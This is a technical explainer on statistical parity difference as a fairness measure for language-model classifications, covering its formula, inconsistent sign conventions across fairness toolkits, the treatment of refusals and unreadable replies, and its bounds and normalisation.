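# Statistical parity difference for language-model classifications: definition, sign and limits

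## What the measure is and how it is computed from a model's labels

Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the share of one group of people that gets a favourable result from a classifier, minus the share of another group that gets it. Researchers devised it for statistical classifiers that learn from tables of records, such as credit files. Auditors now also apply it to large language models that sort documents into categories. IBM's documentation page *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric* covers both conventional machine-learning models and text-classification prompt templates, which are reusable instructions with a gap for the text.

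A language model produces free text. To use it as a classifier, people usually write a prompt that describes the task and names the allowed labels, insert the item, and have a program match the reply to one of those labels. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) did this with five models and a collection of online posts in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*. Their prompt explained what a stance is, gave a target such as Joe Biden, and told the model to answer with a single word, FAVOR or AGAINST.

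The item can start out as a record in a table. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) turned census records into lines of text, with details such as occupation, education and weekly hours, and asked models whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

### The formula

The favourable label is the output that counts as the good outcome for the person or group concerned. For a résumé it might be "shortlist". Software often calls it the positive label. A group's selection rate is the share of its items that receive that label. The reference group is the one an auditor measures against, and the comparison group is the one whose possible disadvantage is in question. With those terms,

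**SPD = P(favourable | comparison) − P(favourable | reference)**

where the vertical bar means "given that the item belongs to". For a finished batch of labels, each probability is simply a selection rate.

Suppose a model reads 200 résumés from each group and shortlists 90 from the comparison group and 110 from the reference group. The selection rates are 90/200 = 0.45 and 110/200 = 0.55, so SPD is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. The model shortlists ten fewer people per hundred from the comparison group than from the reference group. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, computes the same difference in the same order, but calls the comparison group "unprivileged" and the reference group "privileged". IBM calls the comparison group "monitored".

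### Where it came from, and its other names

Pedreschi and colleagues were using the measure by 2009, under the name "sliftd" (Žliobaitė, 2015, *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*). Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer called it the "discrimination score" in 2010, in work on naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) repeats their example, a set of US census records in which about 30% of the men but only 11% of the women had the label "high income". Calders and Verwer subtracted the women's rate from the men's to get a score of 0.19, so with women as the comparison group SPD is −0.19. When a naive Bayes classifier was trained on these records, the SPD of its predictions was about −0.34, a wider gap than in the data. Deleting sex from the training data only brought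 it back to −0.28, because other columns still carried information about sex.

The word "parity" comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011, formally published in 2012). They defined statistical parity as the condition that people who receive a given classification have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. For a yes-or-no label, this means that every group is selected at the same rate. In the résumé example, the comparison group supplies half of the 400 résumés but only 90 of the 200 on the shortlist (45%), so the condition fails, and SPD gives the size of the failure. Dwork and colleagues argued that the condition is not sufficient by itself, because a classifier can meet it and still treat individuals in a blatantly unfair way.

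*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness as synonyms for statistical parity, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives nearly the same list. SPD is therefore also called the "demographic parity difference". Žliobaitė prefers "mean difference", which makes sense because a group's selection rate is the mean of its labels when the favourable label is coded as 1 and any other as 0.

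Some of these names can refer to a different calculation, so a published figure is hard to interpret without its formula. In *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, the demographic parity difference is the highest selection rate minus the lowest, so it has no sign and is 0.10 for the résumés. The "independence gap" in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) is the average distance between each group's mean score and the overall mean. For group rates of 0.45 and 0.55 and an overall rate of 0.50, it is 0.05, half the size of SPD. Dubreuil and colleagues give the SPD formula under the heading "disparate impact", which elsewhere usually means the ratio of the two rates. The order of subtraction also varies. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) subtracts the protected group's rate from the other group's.

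### Whose group, and which output

A table of credit files lists each person's group in a column, but with text the auditor has to decide whose group matters. Cherepanova and colleagues used the sex of the person whose record the model judged. Dubreuil and colleagues used the dialect of the post's author, which a separate program estimated from the wording; they warn that dialect is not a stand-in for race. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, used people mentioned in the text, such as the suspect in an emergency call, for part of their test. A complaint that a woman writes about a man falls in one group by author and in the other by subject, so the same model labels can produce two different SPDs.

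Often nobody has recorded the group, so researchers guess it from names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured how such guesses affect a difference in rates. They ran language models and older name-classification tools on North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, then compared the share of registered Democrats among White and Black voters. The true gap in their sample was 0.529. When they treated each tool's most likely label as the voter's race, the gap shrank by 36% to 65% across tools. Putting people in the wrong group makes the two groups' rates more similar. An SPD computed from guessed groups can have the same error, so a small value may partly reflect wrong guesses.

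Instead of reading the model's reply, a program can read the probability the model assigns to each label's token (the word or piece of a word that it would produce next). Cherepanova and colleagues did this where they could, and read generated answers from the closed commercial models. Computing a selection rate from these probabilities requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the sign of SPD. Suppose each group has four résumés, with scores of 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.90 in the comparison group and 0.35, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 in the reference group. A cut-off of 0.5 selects two résumés from the comparison group and three from the reference group, so SPD is −0.25. A cut-off of 0.8 selects one from the comparison group and none from the reference group, so SPD is +0.25. For this reason, Fairlearn defines parity for numerical predictions as equal selection rates at every possible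 cut-off. Comparing the mean scores, here 0.55 and 0.575, avoids choosing a cut-off but doesn't show who would make the shortlist.

When a model chooses among more than two labels, an auditor can compute one difference per label. Suppose a model sorts 100 loan files per group into approve, refer and decline, with counts of 40, 40 and 20 for the comparison group and 50, 20 and 30 for the reference group. The differences are −0.10 for approve, +0.20 for refer and −0.10 for decline. They sum to zero because every file gets exactly one label. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) takes the root mean square of such differences, which gives one number but loses the direction. An auditor can instead decide which label or set of labels is favourable and compute a single SPD. This only works if some outcomes are better than others,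 and Žliobaitė holds that without such an order there is no discrimination to measure.

Žliobaitė describes three ways to compare more than two groups: every pair, each group against everyone else, or each group against one reference group. For five groups, these give ten, five and four differences respectively. She recommends reporting the largest difference, on the advice of legal experts.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

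Language models sometimes refuse to answer or give an answer that isn't one of the allowed labels. The result can depend on how the auditor handles those replies. Suppose each group has 100 items. The comparison group gets 40 yes, 40 no and 20 refusals, while the reference group gets 50 yes and 50 no.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Comparison rate | Reference rate | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as not favourable | 40/100 = 0.40 | 50/100 = 0.50 | −0.10 |
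| Drop them | 40/80 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0 |

Both rows are calculated correctly. The first applies if a refusal leaves the applicant without the good outcome, and the second covers only the files on which the model gave a verdict. If refused files go to a human reader who says yes to half of them, the comparison group's rate of good outcomes is 0.50 after all. The right way to count refusals therefore depends on what the surrounding system does with them.

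Refusals are sometimes common and uneven across groups, and dropping them then hides a disparity. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about people with mental health conditions, varying the nationality. Two of the models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Treating "answered" as the favourable label gives an SPD of 17/60 − 40/60, or about −0.38. On a second set of prompts, which asked what should be done rather than how the model would feel, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, an SPD of about −0.42.

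The count is also easy to get wrong. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", and at first missed 20 refusals of North Korean prompts because the model's output used a curly apostrophe. The second set's refusal rate for North Koreans was 1.15 times the American rate before they corrected the error and 1.76 times afterward. This result comes from one small model, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how common uneven refusal is, but it shows that a small parsing error can substantially change the measured disparity.

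When a model classifies items, it can leave a very large share without a usable label. In the voter study by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable race label for only 50.5% of voters. It was right about 89.3% of those, or 45.1% of all voters if missing labels count as failures. Refusals accounted for 21 percentage points of the missing labels and "Unknown" answers for 29, and the "Unknown" answers fell disproportionately on older Black voters. Every rewording of the prompt that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy on the names the model did label. In the stance study, the share of replies that were neither FAVOR nor AGAINST ranged from zero for one model to 66% for another on the same collection of tweets. Dubreuil and colleagues call these replies "neutral" and compute accuracy without them.

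Practice differs on how to handle refusals. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, criticize audits for often treating refusals as missing data. They ask auditors to report how they defined a refusal, whether they kept refusals in the calculation, and how often refusals occurred in each group. Guey and colleagues left refusals out of their bias figures and reported them separately. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much rewording a prompt changes a model's verdicts, separates refusals from malformed replies and never assigns a malformed reply to the nearest label. It reports results on the items that every model answered, along with a figure that includes refusals.

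Another option is to calculate bounds by counting all the unclear replies first as one label and then as the other. *AMEL* (2026) did this in a study of how accumulated messages affect models' judgements, where 5,965 of 84,088 replies (7.09%) did not parse to a yes or a no and the rate differed between conditions. The main effect ranged from −0.025 to −0.32 standard deviations, depending on the assignment. If the 20 refusals above were all really no, SPD is −0.10. If they were all really yes, the comparison rate is 60/100 and SPD is +0.10. These extremes are unlikely, as *AMEL* also says of its own, but the range is wide enough that we cannot tell from the labels alone which group the model favours. Reporting SPD with refusals counted, SPD with them dropped and the refusal rate in each group takes little extra work, and it lets a reader see whether the result depends on how refusals are treated.

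### True labels and error rates

Unlike the calculations so far, many other fairness measures require a true label, which is the answer that a data set records as correct. That label may itself be wrong or biased. Suppose recruiters had already marked each of the 400 résumés as suitable or not, and had marked 50 in the comparison group and 80 in the reference group as suitable. The basic quantities would then be as follows.

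| Quantity | Meaning | Comparison | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of items whose true label is favourable | 50/200 = 0.25 | 80/200 = 0.40 |
| True positive rate | Share of truly favourable items that the model labels favourable | 45/50 = 0.90 | 68/80 = 0.85 |
| False positive rate | Share of truly unfavourable items that the model labels favourable | 45/150 = 0.30 | 42/120 = 0.35 |
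| Selection rate | Share of all items that the model labels favourable | 90/200 = 0.45 | 110/200 = 0.55 |

The selection rate counts correct and incorrect shortlistings together. The comparison group has 45 of each, for a total of 90, and the reference group has 68 correct and 42 incorrect, for a total of 110. SPD uses only the totals. AIF360's function likewise ignores the true labels when it also receives predictions. If it receives only true labels, it returns the difference in base rates, here 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, which describes the recruiters' marks rather than the model.

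The main practical advantage of SPD is that it doesn't require true labels. These take time and money to collect, and for some decisions they are never available, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Cherepanova and colleagues chose demographic parity chiefly because they could measure it on a test set without labels. *Machine learning fairness notions* adds that the measure suits cases where the recorded answers are a poor standard because they come from a flawed or biased process. An organisation that logs its model's outputs, and knows or can estimate each person's group, can compute SPD the same day.

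## The sign, the zero point and the choice of favourable label

The résumé model has an SPD of −0.10 because it shortlists 45% of the comparison group and 55% of the reference group. For the same rates, several common tools give +0.10 or an unsigned 0.10. A published figure on its own therefore doesn't show which group did worse.

### Who subtracts what

AIF360 subtracts in the same order as SPD, so a negative value means that the unprivileged group receives the favourable label less often. Amazon Web Services (AWS) subtracts in the opposite order. Its *Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels (DPPL)*, which documents a metric in the SageMaker Clarify service, gives the example of a model that grants loans to 60% of middle-aged applicants ("facet a") and 50% of everyone else ("facet d"). DPPL is facet a's rate minus facet d's, or +0.10, which AWS interprets as a possible bias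 against facet d. With facet d as the comparison group, SPD is −0.10. Kun (2015), in *One definition of algorithmic fairness*, a tutorial with code, also subtracted the protected group's rate from everyone else's.

Google Cloud's *Model bias metrics for Agent Platform* numbers the groups without specifying which might be at a disadvantage. In its example, a model accepts 70 of 200 college applicants from California (slice 1) and 50 of 100 from Florida (slice 2), so the difference is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15. If Florida were slice 1, the same decisions would give +0.15.

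Other tools drop the sign, as Fairlearn does. The R package yardstick also subtracts the smallest group rate from the largest, as its *Demographic parity* page describes. PyTorch's *DemographicParityDifference* is the largest gap between any two groups, which is the same quantity. LangFair is a toolkit made for language models. The sample output in its *Classification Metrics* has ratios both above and below 1 but only positive differences, so the differences must be absolute values.

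The table runs the résumé rates through each of these, and then runs them again with the two rates exchanged.

| Source | Subtraction | Comparison 0.45, reference 0.55 | Comparison 0.55, reference 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Unprivileged − privileged | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| AWS | Facet a − facet d, with the reference group as a | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Kun | Everyone else − protected group | +0.10 | −0.10 |
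| Google Cloud | Slice 1 − slice 2, with the comparison group as slice 1 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Fairlearn | Largest − smallest | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| yardstick | Largest − smallest | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| PyTorch | Largest gap between two groups | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LangFair | Absolute difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With more than two groups, the unsigned figure also doesn't show which groups it compares. Fairlearn illustrates its function with 18 predictions in three groups and gets 0.25. Counting the predictions by hand gives selection rates of 3/4 for group a, 3/6 for group b and 4/8 for group c. Group a has the highest rate and the other two are tied, but the result would also be 0.25 if group a had the lowest rate by the same margin. Users of the yardstick package can restore the sign by replacing the default calculation with their own function.

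More people may soon write this subtraction themselves. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, and advises users in *Clarify availability change* to reproduce the metrics in their own code, calling them "published, industry-standard formulas". But the order of subtraction isn't standard. If a team replaces DPPL with AIF360's function, every value on its monitoring chart will change sign, even if the model hasn't changed.

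### Documentation that contradicts itself

IBM's documentation doesn't make clear which way its software subtracts. A version last updated in May 2025 gives the metric a range of 0.0 to 1.0 but also explains what values under 0 mean. These statements conflict, because a signed difference between two rates ranges from −1 to 1 and an unsigned one can't be negative. IBM says a value under 0 means a higher benefit for the monitored (comparison) group, which would be correct if the software subtracted the monitored group's rate from the reference group's.

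However, the formula in IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics*, which covers an older product, puts the monitored group first, and the same explanation of values under 0 appears just above it. The formula gives −0.10 for the résumés, so the explanation wrongly implies that the comparison group did better. The formula in IBM's *Statistical parity difference*, from March 2022, also starts with the monitored group, but it has the counts in the wrong places. It divides one group's favourable results by the other's, then subtracts the ratio of the group sizes. For the résumés this gives 90/110 − 200/200, or about −0.18. The result always has the same sign as SPD, but not always the same size. IBM describes the metric in words as an ordinary difference in rates, so this is probably a layout mistake.

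The explanation of values under 0 may also be a mistake. IBM describes its disparate impact metric in almost the same way, giving a best score of 0 and explaining what values under 0 mean. But disparate impact is the ratio of the two selection rates, so it can't be negative, and it equals 1 when the rates are equal. Someone seems to have filled in both descriptions from one template. The overview in IBM's *Evaluation metrics* still lists statistical parity difference but gives neither a range nor a direction.

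IBM requires alert thresholds between 0 and 1, and a score below the threshold doesn't trigger an alert. If the software subtracts the other group's favourable rate from the monitored group's, any disadvantage to the monitored group produces a negative score, which is below every permitted threshold and so never triggers an alert. The alert works as intended if the software subtracts in the other order or takes the absolute value.

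TrustyAI, an open-source toolkit that Red Hat includes in its OpenShift AI product, has a similar problem, but a worked example resolves it. TrustyAI's *Bias metrics* defines SPD as p(y=1|Du) − p(y=1|Dp) but calls Du the privileged group and Dp the unprivileged one. The subscripts suggest the opposite, as does the accompanying rule that a negative value means the unprivileged group is at a disadvantage. In TrustyAI's example of 10,000 synthetic records, 242 of 2,014 people in the unprivileged group (0.120) and 2,211 of 7,986 in the privileged group (0.277) have the favourable outcome, and the function returns −0.157. The code therefore subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, and the text swaps the group names.

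Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Monitoring model bias* has the names right, but its sample output is confusing. Its example is a loan model with an SPD of about −0.003, where male applicants are the privileged group. By Red Hat's rule, this means male applicants got the favourable prediction slightly more often. The software's message describes their likelihood as "-0.296764 percentage points lower" than that of the other group. This is strictly correct, because a negative amount lower is higher, but most readers will see the word "lower" and conclude the reverse.

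Holistic AI, another toolkit, uses both orders. Its guide *Binary Classification* defines the difference as the unprivileged group's rate (group b) minus the privileged group's (group a), while its function *holisticai.bias.metrics.statistical_parity* computes a minus b. In the function's example, the model selects three of four people in group a and two of six in group b, which gives +0.417. The guide also interprets the sign inconsistently. It treats a negative difference as unfair to group b, but after dividing that difference by a standard deviation, it treats a positive result as unfair to group b. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign, so one of the two readings is wrong.

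The same guide has a more serious error in its formula for a group's "success rate". The text defines this as the number of positive outcomes divided by all outcomes, which is the selection rate. But the formula divides true positives by all positive predictions, which gives the share of shortlisted people who were suitable. For the résumés, the formula gives 45/90 = 0.50 and 68/110 = 0.62, a difference of −0.12. This is close enough to the real SPD of −0.10 that someone who implemented the formula might never notice the error.

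A four-item test resolves most of these doubts. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, the model selects both items in one group and neither in the other, and the function returns 1.0. Anyone can run the same four items through an unfamiliar tool, then swap the groups and run them again. A signed tool will return 1 for one order and −1 for the other, while an unsigned tool will return 1 both times. A tool that returns anything else isn't computing a difference in selection rates.

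### Choosing the favourable label

The sign also depends on which label counts as favourable. Suppose a model gives every item one of two labels, and let *p* be the comparison group's rate for the first label and *r* the reference group's. The rates for the second label are 1 − *p* and 1 − *r*. The SPD for the second label is then

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *r*) = −(*p* − *r*)

which is the SPD for the first label with its sign reversed. For the résumés, "shortlist" gives 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and "reject" gives 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10. The size is the same, so an unsigned measure gives 0.10 whichever label the auditor picks.

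Problems arise when the software's positive label is not the good outcome. In machine learning, the "positive" class is usually the one the classifier is meant to detect, which can be something harmful. Red Hat's loan model predicts "Will Default?", so the good outcome is 0, and the example explicitly sets the favourable outcome to 0. AIF360 also has a setting for the positive label, but it defaults to 1.

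Toxicity detection is a common case in which the default favourable label can give SPD the wrong sign. Suppose a model screens 200 comments by authors in each group and labels 30 from the comparison group and 16 from the reference group as toxic. If the data use 1 for toxic, AIF360 treats "toxic" as the favourable label by default, and SPD is 30/200 − 16/200 = 0.15 − 0.08 = +0.07. The comparison group's comments are flagged nearly twice as often, but the positive value would normally mean that this group is better off. With "not toxic" as the favourable label, SPD is 0.85 − 0.92 = −0.07, which correctly indicates that the comparison group is worse off.

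"Not toxic" is the favourable label here because the comments are grouped by author, and authors generally want their comments to stay up. If the auditor groups comments by the people they insult, "toxic" could be the favourable label for the same output, because the target of an abusive comment may be better off if the model flags it. For harmless comments that mention a group, a flag removes ordinary discussion of that group, so "not toxic" is again the better choice. The auditor has to decide what happens to a comment after the model labels it, and whom that affects. It is also easy to lose track of the choice partway through. For example, a study of how models classify reports of conflict events defines SPD on one label and tabulates it on another.

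With more than two labels, switching to another label no longer simply reverses the sign. The SPDs for the loan files were −0.10 for approve, +0.20 for refer and −0.10 for decline. They sum to zero, and so do the SPDs in any task where every item gets exactly one label. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, … be the comparison group's rates for each label and *r*₁, *r*₂, … the reference group's. Each set of rates adds up to 1, so the SPDs add up to

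(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …) − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …) = 1 − 1 = 0

Among the loan files, the comparison group gets fewer approvals than the reference group and also fewer refusals. An auditor who looks only at approvals would conclude that the comparison group is worse off, while one who looks only at refusals would conclude the opposite. Which conclusion is right depends on what happens to the files labelled "refer".

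Databricks' *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models* describes a tool that computes fairness scores for each predicted class against all the others. These scores show the whole pattern, but under this identity the signed scores always average to zero across classes, so half the sum of their absolute values is a better summary. For the loan files it is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20, so 20 of the comparison group's 100 files would need a different label to match the reference group's label proportions.

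The identity fails if the model can attach several labels to one item, such as "insult" and "threat" to the same comment, because the rates no longer add up to 1. It also fails if an auditor keeps unreadable replies in the denominator without giving them their own label. If the SPDs of a single-label task don't add up to zero, apart from rounding, some replies are probably missing from the table.

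### What zero means

An SPD of zero means that, in this sample, the two groups received the favourable label at the same rate. Put another way, the label and the group are uncorrelated. To see why, code the favourable label as 1 and any other as 0, code the comparison group as 1 and the reference group as 0, and let π be the comparison group's share of all items. The covariance of two variables is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Here that is

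π*p* − π(π*p* + (1 − π)*r*) = π(1 − π)(*p* − *r*)

The last factor is SPD, so as long as both groups have some items, the covariance is zero exactly when SPD is zero. Because both variables are binary, zero covariance also means that they are independent in the sample, and Fairlearn defines demographic parity as independence. With three or more labels, a zero SPD for one label does not establish independence. If a model approves 40 of 100 loan files in each group but declines 20 in one and 40 in the other, the SPD for "approve" is zero even though the outcome depends on the group.

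SPD takes no account of who was suitable, so it can be zero even when the decision about every applicant is wrong. Fairlearn warns that parity doesn't automatically make a classifier fair, and repeats an example from the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. A company hires the same share of applicants from two groups, so SPD is zero, but it selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen employees are more likely to be unqualified, and their poor performance later gives their whole group a bad record. Even so, Google Cloud's documentation treats a zero as an indication of "no bias" between the two slices, and TrustyAI and Red Hat both describe a model with an SPD of zero as "behaving fairly".

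Google Cloud's college example also shows why a single difference can't establish the absence of bias. The model accepts a larger share of applicants from Florida, so the difference in selection rates favours Florida. But the model is more accurate for Californians, with 170 of 200 decisions correct compared with 70 of 100 for Florida applicants, and Google Cloud describes this as a possible bias in favour of California. Adjusting the model to equalise the selection rates wouldn't necessarily close the gap in accuracy.

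SPD can also be zero for the whole sample when the groups' rates differ within parts of it, and non-zero when they do not. Suppose that one job opening accepts 80% of applicants from either group and another accepts 20% from either group. If 80 of the comparison group's 100 applicants choose the harder opening and 80 of the reference group's 100 choose the easier one, the overall rates are 0.32 and 0.68. SPD is −0.36, although it is zero for each opening. Fairlearn gives the real example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men had a higher admission rate overall, but women had tended to apply to more competitive departments, and only four of 85 departments showed a bias against them. Whether or not there is an overall gap, an auditor should therefore repeat the calculation within each job, department or type of document that has enough items.

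Whether zero is the right target depends on the task. Fairlearn bases the case for demographic parity on the assumption that either the data misrepresent the world, as when a biased organisation recorded the past decisions, or they accurately describe unjust conditions. If neither is true, a gap may reflect a real difference that the model should detect. AWS says the user "must determine" whether a ten-point gap in loan approvals is material.

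An SPD of exactly zero is rare in practice, even when the group has no influence on the outcome. TrustyAI built a second synthetic data set in which outcomes were unrelated to gender, and its SPD was 0.0036. TrustyAI, Red Hat and Holistic AI all treat values between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable, but that band is a convention, and a value inside it doesn't show that the true difference is zero.

### Signed and unsigned averages

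Auditors of language models often compute SPD with several prompts, because changing the prompt can change the labels. Suppose SPD is +0.10 with one prompt and −0.10 with another. The signed values average 0, and the absolute values average 0.10. If both prompts had given −0.10, the signed average would be −0.10, but the absolute average would still be 0.10.

The signed average shows whether the model favours one group overall. In the first case it doesn't, and if an organisation used both prompts equally often on similar applicants, the two groups would end up with the same rate. The absolute average shows how far apart the groups typically are under any one prompt. That matters more to an organisation that will pick one prompt and keep it, because its applicants will face a gap of ten points in one direction or the other. Both averages are needed to tell whether the favoured group depends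 on the prompt. It does when the signed average is near zero and the absolute average is large, and it doesn't when the two are equal in size. The absolute average also needs more caution with small samples, where chance differences increase it.

Dropping the sign causes a similar problem in monitoring. If SPD is −0.10 one month and +0.10 the next, an unsigned chart shows a flat line at 0.10, although the disadvantage has moved from one group to the other. Comparing signed values can also mislead. AWS suggests comparing DPPL with the same difference in the training labels, and takes a smaller DPPL as evidence that the model hasn't increased the bias. Suppose the labels favour facet a by 0.05 and the predictions favour facet d by 0.20. DPPL is then −0.20, which is smaller than +0.05 even though the gap is four times as wide.

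AIF360 notes that the best value of a difference is 0, so anyone using SPD to choose between models has to pick the one with the smallest absolute value. A program that maximised the signed SPD would keep favouring the comparison group well past the point of equal rates, and one that minimised it would do the same for the reference group.

### What to report

To interpret a published SPD, readers need the order of subtraction, the favourable label, the two groups, both selection rates, and the counts behind them. If the comparison group in the résumé example is women and the reference group is men, two sentences can provide all of this: "The model shortlisted 90 of 200 women (0.45) and 110 of 200 men (0.55). With 'shortlist' as the favourable label, SPD (women minus men) is −0.10."

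From this, a reader can work out what any of the tools in the table would return, and can reverse the sign if "reject" is the label of interest. The counts also show how much evidence there is, since 9 of 20 and 11 of 20 would give the same −0.10 from a tenth of the data. If the selection rates come from scores, the cut-off belongs in the report as well. The R function *eval_stats_parity* in fairmetrics requires the user to name the outcome, the group column and the column of predicted probabilities. Its example sets a cut-off of 0.41, and a comment explains that this keeps the overall false positive rate at around 5%.

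## How large it can be, how it compares with a ratio, and its sampling error

The gap between two groups could be several times wider than the ten points in the résumé example if a model shortlists half of all applicants, but −0.10 may be the lowest possible value if it shortlists only 8%.

### The range of possible values

SPD lies between −1 and +1. It reaches −1 only if the model selects everyone in the reference group and no one in the comparison group, and +1 only if it does the opposite. In either case, the overall selection rate equals the favoured group's share of the items. At any other overall selection rate, SPD has a narrower possible range.

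To find that range, let *p* now stand for the overall selection rate and *a* for the reference group's share of all items. Let *c* and *r* be the selection rates of the comparison and reference groups. The overall rate is their weighted average:

*p* = *a r* + (1 − *a*) *c*

For a given *p*, SPD is lowest when as many of the selections as possible go to the reference group. If *p* is no larger than *a*, the reference group can take all of them. Then *r* = *p*/*a* and *c* = 0, so SPD = −*p*/*a*. If *p* is larger than *a*, there are more selections than members of the reference group. Everyone in that group gets one, so *r* = 1, and the rest go to the comparison group, so *c* = (*p* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). SPD is then

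(*p* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) − 1 = −(1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)

In each case the fraction that applies is the smaller of the two. The upper bound follows from exchanging the groups, which replaces *a* with 1 − *a*. Together:

**−min(*p*/*a*, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)) ≤ SPD ≤ min(*p*/(1 − *a*), (1 − *p*)/*a*)**

The table gives both bounds when the reference group supplies 80% of the items.

| Overall selection rate | Lowest possible SPD | Highest possible SPD |
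|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.025 | +0.10 |
| 0.08 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| 0.20 | −0.25 | +1 |
| 0.50 | −0.625 | +0.625 |
| 0.80 | −1 | +0.25 |
| 0.92 | −0.40 | +0.10 |

Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés, 800 from the reference group and 200 from the comparison group, and shortlists 80. If all 80 come from the reference group, the selection rates are 0.10 and 0, and SPD is −0.10. No shortlist of 80 could be worse for the comparison group, but an alert set for values below −0.1 wouldn't trigger. With 79 or fewer places, SPD can't reach −0.1.

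The same alert works much better in the other direction, since SPD would be +0.40 if all 80 places went to the comparison group. A tolerance band of ±0.1 is therefore least sensitive to a disadvantage for the smaller group when selection is rare, as is common in hiring. The pattern reverses when selection is common. If a comment filter passes 92% of comments, SPD can range from −0.40 to +0.10.

### Where the ±0.1 band comes from

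The origin of the band is unclear. TrustyAI, one of the toolkits that use it, gives no source or derivation. *AI Fairness* (Mahoney, Varshney and Hind, 2020), a guide to AIF360 by three IBM employees, doesn't mention a band and advises organisations to define their own acceptable thresholds. In its worked example, a census data set has an SPD by race of −0.105 before adjustment and −0.051 afterwards. The guide treats this as a success because the gap has halved, not because it has met a threshold.

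One possible explanation is that someone converted a ratio into a difference. TrustyAI also accepts selection-rate ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, and 0.8 is the cut-off in the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring. If the reference group's selection rate is 0.5, a ratio of 0.8 means a comparison rate of 0.4 and an SPD of −0.10. But the two limits match only at that reference rate. A ratio of 0.8 gives an SPD of −0.02 when the reference rate is 0.1 and −0.18 when it is 0.9.

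A smaller problem with the limits for the ratio is that the same pair of rates can pass or fail depending on which group the auditor calls the reference. A ratio of 0.8 passes, but exchanging the two groups turns it into 1.25, which is outside the band.

Other auditors use other tolerances. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested language models and conventional classifiers against a limit of 0.05, which they describe as a diagnostic criterion rather than a fairness standard. A model can pass any fixed limit, including theirs, if it selects very few people. One model they tested, with 4 billion parameters, predicted from census records whether people were employed. At the cut-off they had chosen in advance, it selected only 0.094% of 75,763 records, or about 71 people. If men and women each supply half of the records, the gap between their selection rates can't exceed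 about 0.002, so the model passes.

### Dividing by the largest possible gap

SPD is zero when a model accepts no one or everyone, because both groups then have the same selection rate (0 or 1). Near these extremes, SPD must be small because its bounds approach zero.

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, showed this with a logistic regression trained on US census records. She moved the cut-off from 0 to 1 without changing the model or its scores, and the gap between men and women shrank towards zero at both ends. The model was no fairer there, since it still ranked the same people in the same order.

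Her remedy is to divide the gap by the largest one possible at that selection rate. She subtracts the protected group's rate from the favoured group's, so in the order used here the normalised difference is

**normalised SPD = SPD / min(*p*/*a*, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*))**

It is 0 when the rates are equal and −1 when the model accepts everyone in the reference group before anyone in the comparison group. Žliobaitė compares that ordering to an evacuation of the Titanic in which every first-class passenger boards a lifeboat before any third-class passenger does.

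She then compared classifiers trained on the census data, where the favourable label is "high income" and men are the reference group. Some of her rows come from a method called massaging, which changes some men's labels to unfavourable and the same number of women's to favourable before training, until the training labels show no gap.

| Source of the labels | Selection rate | SPD | Normalised SPD |
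|---|---|---|---|
| Census data | 0.247 | −0.199 | −0.544 |
| Naive Bayes, with sex as an input | 0.154 | −0.135 | −0.597 |
| Naive Bayes, without sex | 0.144 | −0.109 | −0.513 |
| Naive Bayes, after massaging | 0.154 | −0.068 | −0.297 |
| Logistic regression, after massaging | 0.221 | −0.069 | −0.213 |

The naive Bayes classifier that used sex had a smaller raw gap than the data, at 13.5 percentage points compared with 19.9, but it also selected far fewer people. Relative to the number of favourable labels it gave out, it favoured men more than the data did, so the normalised gap rose from 54.4 to 59.7. The last two rows have almost the same SPD, but the naive Bayes classifier selected fewer people, so its normalised gap is wider.

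The naive Bayes classifier that Calders and Verwer trained on census data widened the gap instead, to about −0.34. Men supply about two thirds of the census records, so by the bound, a classifier can have an SPD of −0.34 only if it selects at least 23% of people. Žliobaitė's classifier selected 15%, so the two must have had different selection rates.

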